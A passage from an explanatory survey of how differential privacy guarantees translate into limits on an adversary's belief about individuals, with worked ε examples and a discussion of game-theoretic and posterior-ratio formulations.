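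The illustrative agency would accept a fivefold increase for an adversary who knows all this, which allows ε = 0.805. For an adversary who doesn't know how rare the disease is, P₁₀ is 1 and the agency accepts only a doubling, so it needs ε = 0.347. It uses the smaller value for everyone, so a known participant's chance of having the disease can rise from 50% to at most 67%. The statistics add little to what participation has already revealed, so the list of participants needs protection too.

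Pathiraja and Reiter assume that the adversary knows how the noise works, and that one person's presence or illness doesn't change the adversary's beliefs about everyone else. They acknowledge that the second assumption can fail in small datasets or when records are related. When it does, an agency publishing flu counts would have to apply its tolerance to a Pufferfish guarantee instead.

### Adversaries who know everyone else

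Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, study an adversary who knows every record except the target's and is unsure only whether the target is in the data. They mention two alternatives, assuming that records are independent or comparing the release with one that leaves out the target, and don't consider any of the three best in general. At ε = 1, the release can multiply or divide this adversary's probability by at most e. It can change the probability by at most

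(e^(ε/2) − 1) / (e^(ε/2) + 1)

which is 24.5 percentage points. The largest increase is from 37.8% to 62.2%.

An agency can also use this formula to choose ε from a limit on how much any adversary's belief may rise. A limit of 20 percentage points over a year gives a total ε of about 0.81, or 0.068 for each of twelve monthly releases under simple addition. Kazan and colleagues raise the monthly figure to about 0.135 by accepting a 1% chance of exceeding the limit and using a tighter bound on total leakage.

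Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, derive similar limits for datasets of fixed size, where someone else takes the target's place if the target is left out. With Gaussian noise these limits can fail, but in simulations they failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theory allows. In the theory, an output counts as a possible failure if it would expose the target when compared with even one replacement, but the adversary doesn't know who the replacement would be and has to average over all the candidates.

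Sørensen and colleagues write that limits on what an adversary can learn, if they hold for one who knows everyone else's data, hold for any adversary. As with the flu count, this fails when people's records are linked. Here the link is that members of a household always join a study together, so an adversary who doesn't already know everyone else's data can learn more from the results than one who does.

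### Privacy as a game

Bon, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive Privacy*, build the adversary's aims into the definition. A Sender holds the data and chooses a mechanism. A Receiver has a prior, sees the output, updates by Bayes' rule and takes whatever action is expected to harm the Sender's privacy most. The Sender chooses a privacy score S, which falls as the Receiver's beliefs get closer to the truth, and a class of priors to cover. The mechanism is private if, for every dataset and every prior in the class,

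S(before the release) − S(after the release) ≤ κ

except with a small probability δ. Differential privacy is a special case. The Receiver thinks that the data are one of two neighbouring databases, the score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the real one, κ equals ε and δ is zero.

With other scores and priors, even an exact average can qualify. Bon and colleagues prove this for Receivers whose beliefs follow bell curves, using a score computed separately for each person's value. The proof requires that the Receiver's guess at the average not be too many standard deviations from the truth, and that no one person account for most of the Receiver's uncertainty. For 100 people whom the Receiver considers independent and equally uncertain, κ is about 1 if the guess is within one standard deviation and about 9 if it is within three. These values are on a different scale from ε.

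Like hedging privacy, the guarantee does not cover adversaries whose beliefs the data contradict. It is also hard to extend to a second release, because the rule for adding up leakage requires the Receiver's updated beliefs to stay in the class of priors, and releasing an exact average takes them outside it.

They also analyse the suppression of small counts. If the Receiver gives each count at least a 50% chance of being small enough to suppress, κ is ln 2, or 0.69. If that chance may be as low as 1%, κ is 4.6. The proof treats the counts as independent, so it wouldn't cover a table with a published total, because anyone could subtract the visible counts from it.

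Bon and colleagues require the Sender to publish the mechanism and the privacy definition, and neither may depend on the confidential data. That would rule out the approach Song and colleagues took in their tests on activity data, where they estimated a prior from the records it was meant to protect.

### Limiting the change or the final belief

All these guarantees limit how much a release changes an adversary's beliefs. Kazan and colleagues quote critics who think people care more about the adversary's final belief. A rise from 0.1% to 0.27% nearly triples the probability of a disclosure but leaves it very unlikely. Someone whose secret is already likely to come out may worry about a much smaller relative increase.

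Bon and colleagues reply that a limit on the final belief can't distinguish one mechanism from another if the adversary already knows the whole dataset. Sørensen and colleagues argue that the change in belief is more useful to a data holder deciding whether to publish, because a negligible change means negligible added risk. Kazan and colleagues partly answer the critics with their limit in percentage points, which holds whatever the adversary believed before.

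The data holder is responsible for how much a release changes an outsider's belief, but the person in the data is affected by the final belief. An agency can account for both if it assumes a range for outsiders' initial beliefs. To keep anyone who starts at 10% or less from ending above 25%, it must prevent the odds from more than tripling, which means setting ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. It can't guarantee the 25% limit for someone who starts at 60%.
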